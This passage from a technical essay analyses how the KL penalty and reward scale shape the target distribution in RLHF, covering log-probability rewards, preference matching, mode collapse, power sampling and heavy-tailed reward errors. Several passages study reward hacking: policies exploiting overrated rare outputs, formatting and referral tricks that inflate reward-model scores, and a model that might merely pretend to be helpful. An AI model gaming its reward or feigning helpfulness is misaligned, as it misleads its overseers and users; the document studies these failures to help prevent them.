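Conditioning on optimality also makes an agent too optimistic when outcomes are partly random, because it assumes that chance will go its way. Korbak mentions this optimism bias in a forum comment, and Sergey Levine's tutorial on the subject spends much of its length on it. Suppose a safe action always scores −1, while a gamble scores 0 or −10 with equal probability, and the reference model picks each action half the time. The safe action is "optimal" with probability e⁻¹, or 0.37, and the gamble with probability 0.50. Conditioning on optimality therefore picks the gamble 58% of the time, although its average score is −5. Under the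 KL-penalised objective at β = 1, which depends on average scores, the optimal policy picks the gamble 1.8% of the time. The two targets coincide for a single response with a fixed score. They can differ when a model queries a search engine or talks to a person, because the outcome then depends partly on things the model doesn't control.

### Conditioning on a good response

To get a unit out of the Bayesian interpretation, then, we need an event that people could recognise without knowing the scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose the event G that the response is good. The trained model should produce what the reference model would produce, given that the result is good, so its target is proportional to π_ref(y) P(G | y). Setting this equal to a tilt at temperature 1 gives the reward to train on:

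u(y) = log P(G | y).

If annotators label single responses as good or bad, a classifier can learn the log-odds r(y) of "good", and the reward is log σ(r(y)). Pairwise comparisons are harder, because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores mean anything. Wang and colleagues therefore pick a reference response for each prompt and count y as good if an annotator would prefer it to that response. Writing r_ref for the reference response's score, the Bradley-Terry model gives P(G | y) = σ(r(y) − r_ref), and so

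u(y) = log σ( r(y) − r_ref ).

They call this the log-sigmoid-centred transformation. The centring is essential here because the log-sigmoid is a curve, and adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores would shift where they fall on it.

The curve is almost a straight line far below the reference response and almost flat far above it. Wang and colleagues illustrate the flat part with two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. A tilt on the raw scores at temperature 1 multiplies the odds of the slightly better one by about 10, while the transformed reward multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference response is already good, a reader would hardly see the difference between the two, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model could reliably detect it. Far below the reference, with responses that beat it 0.1% and 1% of the time, both rewards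 multiply the odds of the better one by about 10.

We can apply this to the four responses if we treat their scores as Bradley-Terry scores. Wang and colleagues found that the 85th percentile of the reference model's scores is a good default for r_ref. Here the 85th percentile is C's score, since 70% of the probability lies below it and 90% lies at or below it.

| Response | Reference probability | Raw tilt, β = 1 | Conditional on beating C | The same, to the tenth power |
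|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | under 0.001 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.27 | under 0.001 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

The conditional is much closer to the reference model than the raw tilt is, with a divergence of 0.21 nats compared with 0.54. Its normalising constant, 0.30, is the probability that an annotator would prefer a random draw from the reference model to C.

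The target still depends on the reference response. If a response only has to beat A, the most likely answer is B, and D gets 14%. If it has to beat an answer far better than any of the four, σ(r(y) − r_ref) is nearly proportional to exp(r(y)), so the target is nearly the raw tilt with β = 1. The raw tilt on Bradley-Terry scores therefore has a Bayesian reading only at β = 1, and it requires the odd condition that an annotator prefers the response to an almost unbeatable one.

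Annotator noise is less of a problem under this reading, because the evidence is itself an annotator's verdict. If a team replaces single votes with majorities of five, the scores spread out, but the event also becomes a panel's verdict, so the target can still be an exact conditional. But the size of the update still reflects how consistently annotators prefer an answer, not how much the preference matters. In the medical example, if the worse answer of each pair serves as the reference, conditioning multiplies the odds of the typo-free answer by 1.96 and those of the safe dose by only 1.2.

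### The exponent comes back

After deriving their target, Wang and colleagues raise P(G | y) to the power 1/γ, where γ is the coefficient of the KL penalty, so that engineers can control the trade-off between reward and divergence. The target is the reference model conditioned on G only when γ = 1. With γ = 1/5, the target conditions on five independent annotators all preferring the response. With γ = 0.1, it conditions on ten annotators all preferring it, and the last column of the table shows the result. For most other values of γ, the target does not correspond to conditioning on any natural event.

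Their experiments swept over γ, so they test the shape of the reward but not whether 1 is the right exponent. The policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and the reward models were 220-million-parameter networks trained on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data. For harmlessness, the reference responses were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the team scored 64 samples per prompt and used the scores to train a predictor of the 85th percentile. After 20,000 training steps at each setting, they evaluated the results with a larger reward model fitted to the same preference data and with a prompted PaLM 2 model. The transformed reward beat the raw one under both evaluations at every level of divergence from the reference model.

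The details fit the idea that the improvement comes from the flat part of the curve. At matched divergence, the models trained on transformed rewards gave fewer responses with very low or very high scores. They also relied less on two tricks that raise reward-model scores, formatting answers as lists and telling people to see a therapist or other professional. Centring alone changed nothing, as expected from the invariance to constants, and using the log-sigmoid without a reference response for each prompt made results worse. The transformed reward needed a smaller γ than the raw one to reach a given divergence, because a response that is already good has little more to gain.

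If the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness are each log-probabilities, and the two judgements are independent given the response, their sum is the log-probability that the response is good on both counts. Raw scores can't be added this way. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats its reference 90% of the time on each property with one that does so 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. The raw scores have the same sum, so a tilt on that sum treats the responses alike. The transformed rewards favour the balanced response by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or 1.8. In this sense, treating rewards as log-probabilities fixes their units relative to each other. Wang and colleagues still tuned the reference responses to shift weight between the properties, and they say their choices are probably not optimal.

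Another way to condition on quality uses no exponent. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes training a model from the start on text labeled as good or bad, then having it generate text with the good label. Among the ways of using feedback during pretraining that the thesis compares, this gave the best alignment and the best resistance to adversarial prompts. The target has no temperature, but someone has to decide which text gets the good label. Korbak reports that in one set of runs, only about the safest 5% of sentences got it.

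### Choosing as often as annotators do

Preference matching, which Jiancong Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024, also fixes the units but drops the prior. They argue that if 60% of annotators prefer answer B and 40% prefer answer A, the model should give B 60% of the time. Under the natural extension of the Bradley-Terry model to more than two responses, annotators choose response y with probability proportional to exp(r(y)), and the policy should do the same.

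Which penalty would produce such a policy? Let the objective be the average of r(y) + R(π(y)), where R is an unknown function of the response's probability p. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to p must be the same for every response:

r(y) + R(p) + p R′(p) = constant.

We want the optimum to satisfy r(y) = log p + constant, whatever the scores are. Substituting gives R(p) + p R′(p) = −log p + constant. The left side is the derivative of p R(p), so integrating and dividing by p gives

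R(p) = −log p + c₁ + c₂/p.

The last two terms have the same average under every policy that gives each response nonzero probability, so they don't affect which policy is best. That leaves the average of −log π(y), which is the policy's entropy, with a coefficient of 1.

A KL penalty with coefficient β is equivalent to an entropy bonus with coefficient β plus a reward of β log π_ref(y). Setting β to 1 is therefore not enough for preference matching, because the target still depends on the reference model. If annotators prefer B 60% of the time but the reference model gives A 90% of the time, the KL-penalised target at β = 1 gives B only 14% of the time. With no penalty, the target gives B every time. Xiao and colleagues regard the distortion from the reference model as a bias of standard RLHF, and call its extreme form, in which minority preferences vanish, preference collapse.

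If we think of π_ref as a prior, this bias is the prior's intended effect. The prior matters because dropping π_ref amounts to starting from a uniform distribution over all possible strings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of length 100. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and readable answers would have to outscore it by hundreds of points to make up for their rarity. Xiao and colleagues deal with this by matching preferences only among responses that look like natural text, which restores some of the reference model's knowledge.

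The appeal of preference matching also depends on why annotators disagree. If they are split over two styles of poem, there is a good case for a model that writes both. In the medical example, 40% of annotators preferred the dangerous dose because they couldn't tell it was dangerous, and a model that matched them on that pair would recommend it 40% of the time.

### When statisticians replace the likelihood with a loss

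Statisticians have studied updates without a likelihood for their own reasons. Often they care about one feature of a population, such as its median, and don't want to invent a full model of how the data arose. In 2016 Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker showed that they can still update a prior over a parameter θ, using any loss that measures how badly θ fits the data:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · exp( −w · loss(θ, data) ).

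Their main requirement is coherence, which means that updating on one batch of data and then on another must give the same answer as updating on both together. This forces the exponential form but does not determine the weight w. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and w = 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem. With any other loss, someone must choose w, which statisticians call the learning rate. Replacing the loss with −r and w with λ gives the tilt.

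When a likelihood is available, it determines w. Suppose we estimate a length from noisy measurements, using squared error as the loss. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the Bayesian weight w is 1/(2s²). For s = 10 centimetres, w is 50 when we measure in metres and 0.005 when we measure in centimetres. This difference exactly offsets the change in the squared error, so the weighted loss is the same in either unit.

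The general methods for choosing w also calibrate it against something outside the loss. Peter Grünwald's SafeBayes processes the data in order and picks the w whose successive posteriors best predict each next observation. Holmes and Walker choose w to match the information a conventional Bayesian would expect to gain from the same experiment. With Simon Lyddon, they later chose it to match the spread of estimates obtained by randomly reweighting the data. Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin adjust w until regions meant to contain the true θ 95% of the time do so in resampled data.

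Very little of this carries over to a language model's responses. A statistician has many observations of one unknown quantity, and as they accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting value for any fixed w. The weight mainly affects how wide the posterior is in the meantime. A reward tilt applies one score once, so the weight's effect doesn't diminish. There is also no true response for a region of the target to contain. SafeBayes has the closest analogue, which is to train models at several temperatures and keep the one whose outputs people like best. The new judgements then determine the temperature, and this procedure doesn't depend on interpreting the tilt as a Bayesian update.

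### Does an exact conditional matter?

So anyone who can name the event and estimate its probability can use an exact conditional. When Korbak posted a version of the Bayesian argument on the Alignment Forum, commenters disagreed mainly about whether an exact conditional is worth the trouble.

One commenter accepted the distinction between choosing a target and approximating it, but thought that in practice the best policy often has zero entropy. On this view, a model should give the output that looks best in light of its beliefs, and randomising only makes the output worse. If we want ten different drafts, we should reward variety, since there is no reason closeness to web text would produce the right kind. The KL penalty is then a training aid that keeps the policy exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can follow. A second commenter disagreed, arguing that it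 was very important to use RLHF in a way that corresponds to some conditional of the original model. People may never be able to give good feedback on a goal as complex as telling the truth, in which case staying near existing data protects against optimising bad feedback. And if the goal is a good predictor of the world, the penalty lets us interpret the feedback as selecting a particular conditional distribution.

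Korbak's replies mostly support the second view. He suggested that web text may already roughly reflect human preferences and need only a small correction, in which case the reward model has to be accurate only on similar text. He also said that a Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly anyway. He thought much of the disagreement was philosophical, about whether a language model is a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. Jacob Hilton expected that any sensible method of limiting the change to the policy could be made to work, as long as training changes it only a little. Korbak found this plausible and added that most such methods impose a KL penalty implicitly.

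The two sides are closer on some tasks than they sound. Conditioning on "this is the shortest path" through a maze gives only the shortest path, which is what another commenter wanted when objecting to probability spread over several good ones. An exact conditional keeps only the entropy that the evidence leaves. The sides disagree about β when the evidence is graded, as with a response that 80% of readers would call good. Those who see randomness as just a hedge against a poor reward model should lower β as the reward model improves, while those who want the target to be a conditional have no such reason to lower it.

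The second view also conflates two reasons for the penalty. One is distrust of the reward model, which favours staying close to the reference model, and any high temperature achieves that. The other is the wish for an interpretable predictor, which favours an exact conditional of the reference model, and this can be far from it. For example, conditioning on a yes-or-no property that one response in a billion has gives a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from the reference model.

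The fullest case that the tilt is exactly a Bayesian update comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a series of posts about using language models as predictors of the world rather than as agents. In the fifth post, *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider the hypothesis that RLHF produces a conditional of the pretrained model. They write that if Korbak's result holds in practice, a KL penalty helps make this hypothesis true, and the penalty's coefficient sets the strength of the update. A strong penalty gives a modest update, while having no penalty gives an infinite one, as if the observation were "absolute truth".

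That last comparison works for evidence that a response either satisfies or doesn't. In their example, the reward is 1 if a camera image contains a cat and 0 if it doesn't. At β = 1 the tilt makes each cat image only 2.7 times as likely relative to the rest, and the target becomes the exact conditional only as β approaches zero. With log-probability rewards, the target is the exact conditional at β = 1, and a lower β overshoots it. One reader of the post asked whether RL as practised, with weak penalties, resembles a Bayesian update on a pretend dataset containing fifty copies of each example. For a log-probability reward at β = 1/50, this is exactly right. A single Bayesian update would multiply the odds of a response that is good with probability 0.9, relative to one at 0.3, by 3, but this tilt multiplies them by 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³.

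Some current practice goes further and sets β = 0, which removes the penalty for diverging from the reference model. *Lecture 10*, a companion to Lambert's RLHF Book, shows such a run on a 7-billion-parameter model. Over about a million episodes, the reward rises, while the divergence rises and then fluctuates. The formal target is the infinite update, but the run stops well short of it. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that stopping early often works about as well as an explicit penalty, though they don't believe the proof of convergence to a Bayesian posterior applies to early stopping.

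Their practical advice, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' derivation, is to ask people for the probability that an output has some yes-or-no property and use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Failing that, they suggest a bounded reward, which at least limits the size of the update. They are less sure that anyone would know which event the model had conditioned on, even if the reward were in the right units. A model trained for helpfulness might have conditioned on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", and both would earn the same reward.

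Conditioning exactly on evidence E makes no response more than 1/P(E) times as likely as it was under the reference model, because the new probability of a response y is π_ref(y) P(E | y)/P(E), and P(E | y) is at most 1. In the "beats C" example, P(E) = 0.30, so the limit is a factor of 3.3. An output that the reference model produces once in a billion attempts would stay extremely rare, however badly the reward model overrated it. Raising P(E | y) to the tenth power increases the limit to about 220. A tilt on unbounded scores has no limit that holds regardless of the scores.

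Work on reward errors suggests that the upper bound on a log-probability reward is useful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that if the error in a reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the reference model. With such a tail, the tilt's normalising constant is infinite at every temperature, so the target distribution doesn't exist. A log-probability can't exceed zero, which rules out enormous overestimates.

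However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the reference model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL constraint can't reliably control an advanced agent when the reference model is a Bayesian predictor of trusted behaviour. A properly uncertain predictor assigns some probability to behaviour that the people it imitates would never show, particularly in situations it hasn't seen. Even if the tilted distribution raises that probability by only a small factor, the result may be too high.

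## How scale and temperature decide how concentrated the target is

Neither preference data nor the Bayesian reading fixes r/β in general, and this ratio largely determines how varied the finished model's answers can be. Fine-tuned models often give nearly the same answer every time. Researchers call this mode collapse (a mode is a peak in a probability distribution) and often blame "mode-seeking" training. These terms cover two different problems. In one, the target is broad but training finds only part of it, as when a single bell curve is fitted to a two-peaked target by minimising reverse KL and settles on one peak. In the other, the target itself is concentrated, so even a policy that matches it perfectly gives one answer.

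GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a concentrated target often causes mode collapse. Unlike a single bell curve, a language model's distribution can have two peaks, and a flexible enough policy reaches the target whichever of the two divergences it minimises. They therefore examine the policy that completely successful training would produce, and find that under common settings it would have very little variety.

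Every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability under the tilt, because exp(r/β) is never zero, but that probability can be far too small to matter. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It bases this on the probabilities being above zero, which is not enough to prevent collapse.

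### Small gaps at low temperatures

In logarithms, the ratio between two responses' probabilities under the tilt is

log( p_β(y) / p_β(y′) ) = log( π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′) ) + ( r(y) − r(y′) ) / β.

If both responses have the same reference probability, only the last term remains, so the ratio of their target probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their scores. GX-Chen and colleagues take a score gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. The last term is then 100, and the higher-scoring response is e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other.

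At a very low temperature, responses share the probability only if their scores are nearly equal. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give any of 1,000 responses, whose scores are spaced 0.001 apart. At β = 0.1, the best response gets about 1% of the target probability, and the top 230 together get 90%. At β = 0.001, the best gets 63% and the top five together get 99.3%. A learned reward model is unlikely to be accurate to a thousandth of its range, so errors in the scores would largely decide which response gets the most probability.

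Real responses are rarely equally likely under the reference model, though. The log-probabilities of two long texts can easily differ by 100 nats, which would exactly offset the gap in GX-Chen and colleagues' example. Setting the log-ratio to zero gives the temperature at which two responses have equal probability:

β = (score gap) / (difference in log reference probability).

Response D scores 3 points more than A, but A is four times as likely under the reference model, a difference of 1.39 nats. The two are equally likely under the target at β = 2.16, with A more likely at higher temperatures and D at lower ones. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. Two peaks had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log reference probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, which gives a predicted switch at β = 0.132. The trained policy switched from the common peak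 to the higher-scoring one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

So the temperature sets how much extra score makes up for an output being rarer under the reference. A single β makes two outputs equally likely only if their differences in score and rarity are in that proportion, so tuning β can't generally make a whole set of good answers equally likely. In another of their simulations, with equal reference probabilities, a low β put all the probability on the top-scoring output. A high β covered the good outputs better, though still unevenly, but also gave more probability to bad ones.

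Penalising KL(π_ref, policy) instead of KL(policy, π_ref) changes the family of targets. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, if the reference model can produce a top-scoring response, the optimum becomes

β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest score that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the four responses at β = 0.1, this gives D 95% and A 1.3%, while the exponential tilt gives A less than one part in a trillion. Low-scoring responses fare much better, but the target can still be highly concentrated. The choice of scale remains too, because doubling the scores, Λ and β together changes nothing.

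### When the scores are equal

If two responses have the same score, the term containing β disappears, and the ratio of their probabilities under the tilt equals the ratio under the reference model at every temperature. This is usually the case in mathematics and programming, where a checker gives 1 to any correct answer and 0 to the rest. Suppose the checker accepts two solutions, and the reference model produces one 15 times as often as the other. Lowering β moves probability from wrong answers to right ones, but the common solution stays 15 times as likely as the rare one. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that better exploration wouldn't help, because the optimum preserves the imbalance. The same holds for the other KL penalty they consider.

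GX-Chen and colleagues think preserving these proportions is a fault, but anyone who wants an exact conditional of the reference model wants them preserved. If the two answers are competing diagnoses and the reference model's odds of 15 to 1 are well calibrated, evening out the odds discards information. If the answers are two proofs of the same theorem, the odds may only reflect which proof textbooks prefer, and I see little reason to keep them.

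### Making good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the rewards so that all good answers have the same probability under the target. They call it Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. For each batch of responses sampled from the policy, it works as follows:

1. Count a response as good if its reward is at least some threshold τ.
2. Among the good responses, pick the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
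3. Replace the reward of each good response y with r(z) + β( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ).
4. Leave the other rewards alone, and train as usual.

The bonus exactly offsets how much rarer a good response is than the anchor z, so every good response has the same weight before normalisation, π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β). For example, with a threshold of 2 and β = 1, C and D are the good responses and C is the anchor. D's reward becomes 2 + log 2, or about 2.69, and C and D each get 35% of the target. At β = 0.1, they each get 50%.

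In the simplest language-model experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted. Across a range of β, all but one of the runs with ordinary rewards ended up giving a single answer. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still gave the two numbers nearly equally often.

The ordinary runs fit the theory less well than they appear to. The rewards were equal, so the target keeps the reference model's odds between 1 and 2. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the likelier answer under the reference model, which implies that some settled on 2. The target never gives 2 a higher probability than 1, so the training process must have caused the collapse in those runs.

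The team also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model and tested it on creative questions. They compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Method | Training reward | Reward from a different model | Distinct responses | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
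| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, KL(π_ref, policy) penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the second reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct responses. MARA with the usual penalty is therefore hard to distinguish from RLOO on either measure, while the other version is ahead by about two standard errors on both. Semantic diversity didn't improve.

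A third test used chemical language models, which generate molecules as text, with a fixed budget of reward evaluations. MARA raised the average number of unique molecules scoring above 0.80 from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. The number of structurally different groups fell from 67 to 59 on the first task and rose from 35 to 36 on the second, so the extra molecules did not widen the range of structures.

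Equal probability makes sense when the task is to pick a number at random. Elsewhere it seems to me about as arbitrary as a temperature, because someone has to set the threshold. Lowering it from 2 to 1 in the four-response example makes B as likely as D, at 29% each, although D scores two points more. For rewards without a known range, GX-Chen and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at a percentile of each batch's scores, but that threshold moves as the policy improves. The balance between good and bad responses still depends on r/β.

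MARA gives every string above the reward threshold the same probability, so a joke with a hundred acceptable wordings gets a hundred times the probability of a joke with one. It also removes the reference model's protection against strings that the reward model scores too highly by mistake. A string 1,000 nats less likely than the anchor under the reference model gets a bonus of 1,000β, so if the reward model wrongly scores it above the threshold, the target makes it as likely as the anchor. Training may never sample such a string, but in that case the model is protected only because training is incomplete.

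*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a different target, in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The method divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which removes the advantage of already being common. Doubling all the rewards leaves this target unchanged, but adding a positive constant to them makes it flatter, so the target depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point instead of an arbitrary choice of unit. If we add a KL penalty, β interpolates between this target and the reference model, and the unit matters again.

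### The model's own probabilities as a reward

A reward that is a log-probability comes in nats, which might seem to settle the strength. The reference model supplies one such reward without any annotators: log π_ref(y). Putting it into the tilt gives

π_ref(y) · exp( log π_ref(y) / β ) = π_ref(y)^(1 + 1/β),

up to normalisation. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, use this identity to connect reinforcement learning with the power distribution, which raises each response's probability to a power α and rescales. A temperature of 1 gives α = 2, and a temperature of 1/3 gives α = 4.

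Every whole-number exponent α has an exact Bayesian interpretation. At α = 4, for example, the target is the distribution of a response given that four independent draws from the reference model were identical. The number of draws is a natural unit, and we can describe the event without mentioning β, but we still have to decide how many draws should agree.

Interest in this target comes from a surprising result in *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025). Sampling from a base model's power distribution, without training or a reward, nearly matched GRPO on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and could beat it on programming problems. It also avoided the loss of variety across repeated samples. The sampler regenerates an answer from a random position, then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that depends on how likely each version is.

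Lowering the usual sampling temperature gives a different result from the power distribution because it sharpens each token's distribution separately. In an example adapted from theirs, a model writes "ab" 44% of the time and "ba" and "bb" 28% each. At α = 2, the power distribution raises the chance of starting with "a" from 44% to 55%, because "ab" is the most likely whole text. Squaring the probabilities one token at a time lowers it to 38%, because "b" is the more likely first token. *Scalable Power Sampling* approximates the power distribution without the repeated regeneration and with less than a tenth of the delay.

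Tomihari and Sato explain when a larger exponent α helps. As α rises, the average of any true measure of quality changes at a rate equal to its covariance with log π_ref under the current power distribution. Sharpening therefore improves accuracy only while more probable answers tend to be more accurate. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, ordinary sampling solved 50.8% of problems, token-by-token sharpening 68.3% and power sampling 71.4%. Power sampling also made a network with random weights more confident, but it solved no problems. These tests used α = 4, the default from Karan and Du.

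In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained models towards power distributions instead of sampling from them approximately. In some runs they added a reward for correct answers with β = 0.0001. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems the models solved on a single attempt at the end of training.

| Exponent α | Qwen2.5-3B, sharpening only | Qwen2.5-3B, with task reward | Llama-3.2-3B, sharpening only | Llama-3.2-3B, with task reward |
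|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3 | 66.9 | 38.5 | 50.9 |
| 1.25 | 61.7 | 66.7 | 38.5 | 51.6 |
| 2 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 17.6 | 50.9 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 65.6 | 9.2 | 50.2 |

The cause is mostly length. Each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than one, so short texts tend to be more probable, and a larger exponent widens their advantage. When Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to maximise its log-probability under the original model, its accuracy ended at 19.6%, compared with 60.0% when they fixed the response length during training. In a similar run on a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell even as the training reward kept rising.

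They conclude that sampling from a power distribution works as well as it does because limited computation can't fully reach the target. That fits the good results from stopping training early, where Qwen's best checkpoint at α = 4 solved 63.4%. Their evidence against power sampling on harder problems is less clear. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, power sampling solved 27.6% at α = 4, against 29.5% for ordinary sampling from the same 4-billion-parameter model. But their sampler solved only 22.4% at α = 1, where the target is the original model, so something other than the target was lowering its accuracy.

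### When annotators prefer familiar text

A power of the reference model can also get into the target without anyone choosing it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to read, and that a model's log-probability roughly measures familiarity. Leaving out noise, they write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + κ log π_ref(y),

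where r_true is real quality and κ is the strength of the bias. The tilt then becomes

π_ref(y)^(1 + κ/β) · exp( r_true(y) / β ),

up to normalisation. If κ is positive, lowering the temperature now increases the imbalance between equally good answers. With κ equal to β, a response that was 15 times as likely as its equal becomes 225 times as likely.

The estimate of κ comes from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. Each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with those from GLM 4.5. More likely text was therefore rated more helpful, but some of the higher ratings may reflect real quality, since equally correct responses can still differ in clarity or completeness.

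Zhang and colleagues fitted κ = 0.57 to the average log-probability per token, but the tilt uses the total for the whole response, so κ has to be divided by the response length before it goes into the exponent. For a 200-token response, the coefficient on the total is about 0.003. At β = 0.1 this gives a power of 1.03, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 6.7. At β = 0.001 the power rises to 3.9. Like β, κ is in points of reward per nat, so an estimate from one rating scale doesn't carry over to a reward model with another.

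*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that neither more preference data nor a perfect fit to annotators' preferences would remove a bias that the annotators share. The paper also cautions that fine-tuned models do not always collapse. In its experiments with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses without a reward, some models were more varied than their target.

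Zhang and colleagues change the prompt rather than the target distribution. They ask the model for five responses and a probability for each, so even the most typical reply contains some variety. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly.

### When there is no target

When scores are heavy-tailed, the case that *Catastrophic Goodhart* studies, the tilted distribution doesn't exist at any temperature because its normalising constant Z is infinite. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, and a heavy tail shrinks too slowly to offset the growth of exp(r/β). If the scores instead follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, Z is finite for every β, and the tilt raises the mean score by s²/β.

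The paper's proof constructs policies that exploit such a tail. Suppose the reference model's chance of scoring above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. A policy can behave just like the reference model except that, one time in 1,000, it gives a response that scores above 10,000. This raises the average score by about 15 points, with a divergence from the reference model of only 0.02 nats. Giving responses that score above a million one time in 100,000 raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. With even higher scores given even more rarely, a policy can reach any average reward with arbitrarily little divergence, so the penalised objective has no maximum. If the huge scores are errors, users gain almost nothing, because the policy's behaviour has hardly changed.

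A model with a limited response length has finitely many responses, so Z is finite and the tilted distribution exists. The paper still treats a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. At ordinary temperatures, the target would then concentrate on the responses with the largest reward errors.

Tests of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, gave mostly reassuring results. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the small model's scores for random tokens, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for token sequences that Starling overrates found none worth exploiting. Outputting the best sequence 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The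 search covered only a tiny part of the space, so it can't rule out worse cases.

Light tails guarantee that the tilt exists, but they don't guarantee that it produces useful outputs. The paper proves that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then usefulness grows without bound as β falls. Real errors probably aren't independent of usefulness. The paper suggests this is why earlier experiments found that optimising a reward model too hard made outputs worse, even though the reward models the paper tested seem light-tailed.

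A monotone transformation of the reward can determine whether the target exists. In the 1/x³ example, replacing r with log r makes Z finite for every β above 1/3. Capping r makes Z finite at every temperature and preserves the order except for ties above the cap. Conversely, exponentiating normally distributed scores preserves their ranking but makes them heavy-tailed, so the tilt no longer exists.

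Capping the reward is safe when the extreme scores are mistakes, but extreme scores can also be accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of an agent that trades stocks. Stock returns are heavy-tailed, and a capped reward would give the agent no reason to care about the largest gains and losses. A cap gives all outcomes above it the same reward, so someone has to judge whether the differences among those outcomes are real.

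## How training pipelines set the scale

Engineers have to choose a scale for r/β before training, and they mostly choose it by convention. Each convention holds one quantity constant, such as the spread of the scores or the policy's divergence from the reference model. Engineers then tune one number until the outputs look good. Because the conventions hold different quantities constant, they lead to different targets when the reward model, the prompt or the policy changes.

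### Standardising the scores

Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference model's responses. In some experiments they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, each time with a new random final layer, so the retrained models might not share a scale. After normalisation, the unit of β is one standard deviation of reward per nat, with the standard deviation taken over the reference model's responses. The scores of responses A to D already have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference model, so normalising them only subtracts the mean and leaves every tilt unchanged.

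Dividing rewards by their standard deviation under the reference model removes the reward model's arbitrary unit, but makes the tilt depend on how much the reference model's responses vary in score. Suppose a team switches to a reference model whose scores have half the standard deviation because it rarely makes bad mistakes. The normalised gap between any two given responses doubles, so at the same β the factor by which the tilt multiplies their odds is squared, and the better starting model gets a stronger tilt without anyone having chosen it.

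OpenAI shifted the reward scores for its instruction-following model InstructGPT so that responses written by its labelers averaged 0, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The shift doesn't affect the tilt, and OpenAI did not rescale the scores, so they stayed in Bradley-Terry units. In the formal target with β = 0.02, a reward gap of 1 between two responses multiplies their odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

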